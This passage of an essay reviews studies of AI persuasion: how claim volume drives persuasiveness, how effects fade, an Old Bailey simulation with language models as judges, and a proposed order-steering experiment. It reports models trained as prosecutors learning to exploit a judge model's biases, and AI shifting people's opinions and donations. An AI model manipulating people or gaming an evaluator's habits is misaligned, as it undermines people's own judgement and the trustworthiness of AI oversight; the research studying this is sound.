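The results also suggest that an AI may gain more persuasive power by adding a lot of material on one side than by reordering a balanced set. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion,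 while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't show that the original change would have failed a robustness test, since people may have forgotten the arguments. The fading also doesn't undo what people did in the meantime. In the fourth experiment, talking to an AI increased the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity by 21 percentage points. The effect on a new donation had disappeared about four and a half months later, but the charity still had the original money.

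### A simulation that reversed the evidence

Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested the effect of order directly in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), but with language models as the judges. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trial into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each supported conviction. Six other models then acted as the court and received the evidence in three rounds. The prosecution's order began with the evidence most favourable to conviction, and the defence's order was the reverse.

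The main baseline was therefore the same evidence in the other order. For some trials, the researchers also compared the models' beliefs with an approximate Bayesian calculation. They report that the models partly ignored order but still convicted more often when the evidence came in the prosecution's order, even when told to follow Bayes' rule.

The conviction rates in their main table come from the first round, so they don't measure path dependence. With those instructions, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases in the prosecution's order and 22% in the defence's. But by then it had seen a different third of the evidence in each order, so an ideal Bayesian would probably have reached different verdicts too. A difference shows path dependence only if it remains after the third round, when the model has seen all the evidence in both orders.

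Cheng and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as primacy, in which the models discount weak evidence that arrives after strong evidence. But they also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which suggests that the models gave the later evidence considerable weight.

In another experiment, they trained small models to act as prosecutors and rewarded them for raising the court's belief in guilt. GPT-5-mini played the court and started with a belief of 0.5, so the largest possible increase was 0.5. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B raised the belief by an average of 0.29. The average increase was 0.41 after training against courts instructed to follow Bayes' rule, and 0.46 after training against courts with a variety of biases.

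This supports the concern that a model can learn to exploit a judge's habits without anyone telling it how. But the prosecutors also chose what to present in each round and how to word it, and the experiment didn't test the same statements in random order, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from order. They also don't show whether people would respond as GPT-5-mini did.

A better experiment could build on Qiao and Lagnado's mock trials, which measured opinion after people had heard both sides in one of two orders. To measure steering, researchers could give everyone the same arguments for and against a policy. One group would read them in random order, one in an order chosen by an AI that favours the policy, and one in an order chosen by an AI that opposes it. Each person would give an opinion after reading all the arguments and again a few months later.

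The difference between the two AI groups would be *S*, and the random group would provide a baseline. The later ratings would help show whether the effect of order fades. Fixing the text would exclude much of what makes conversation persuasive, such as answering each person's doubts, so *S* would measure only the influence the AI gets from choosing the order.
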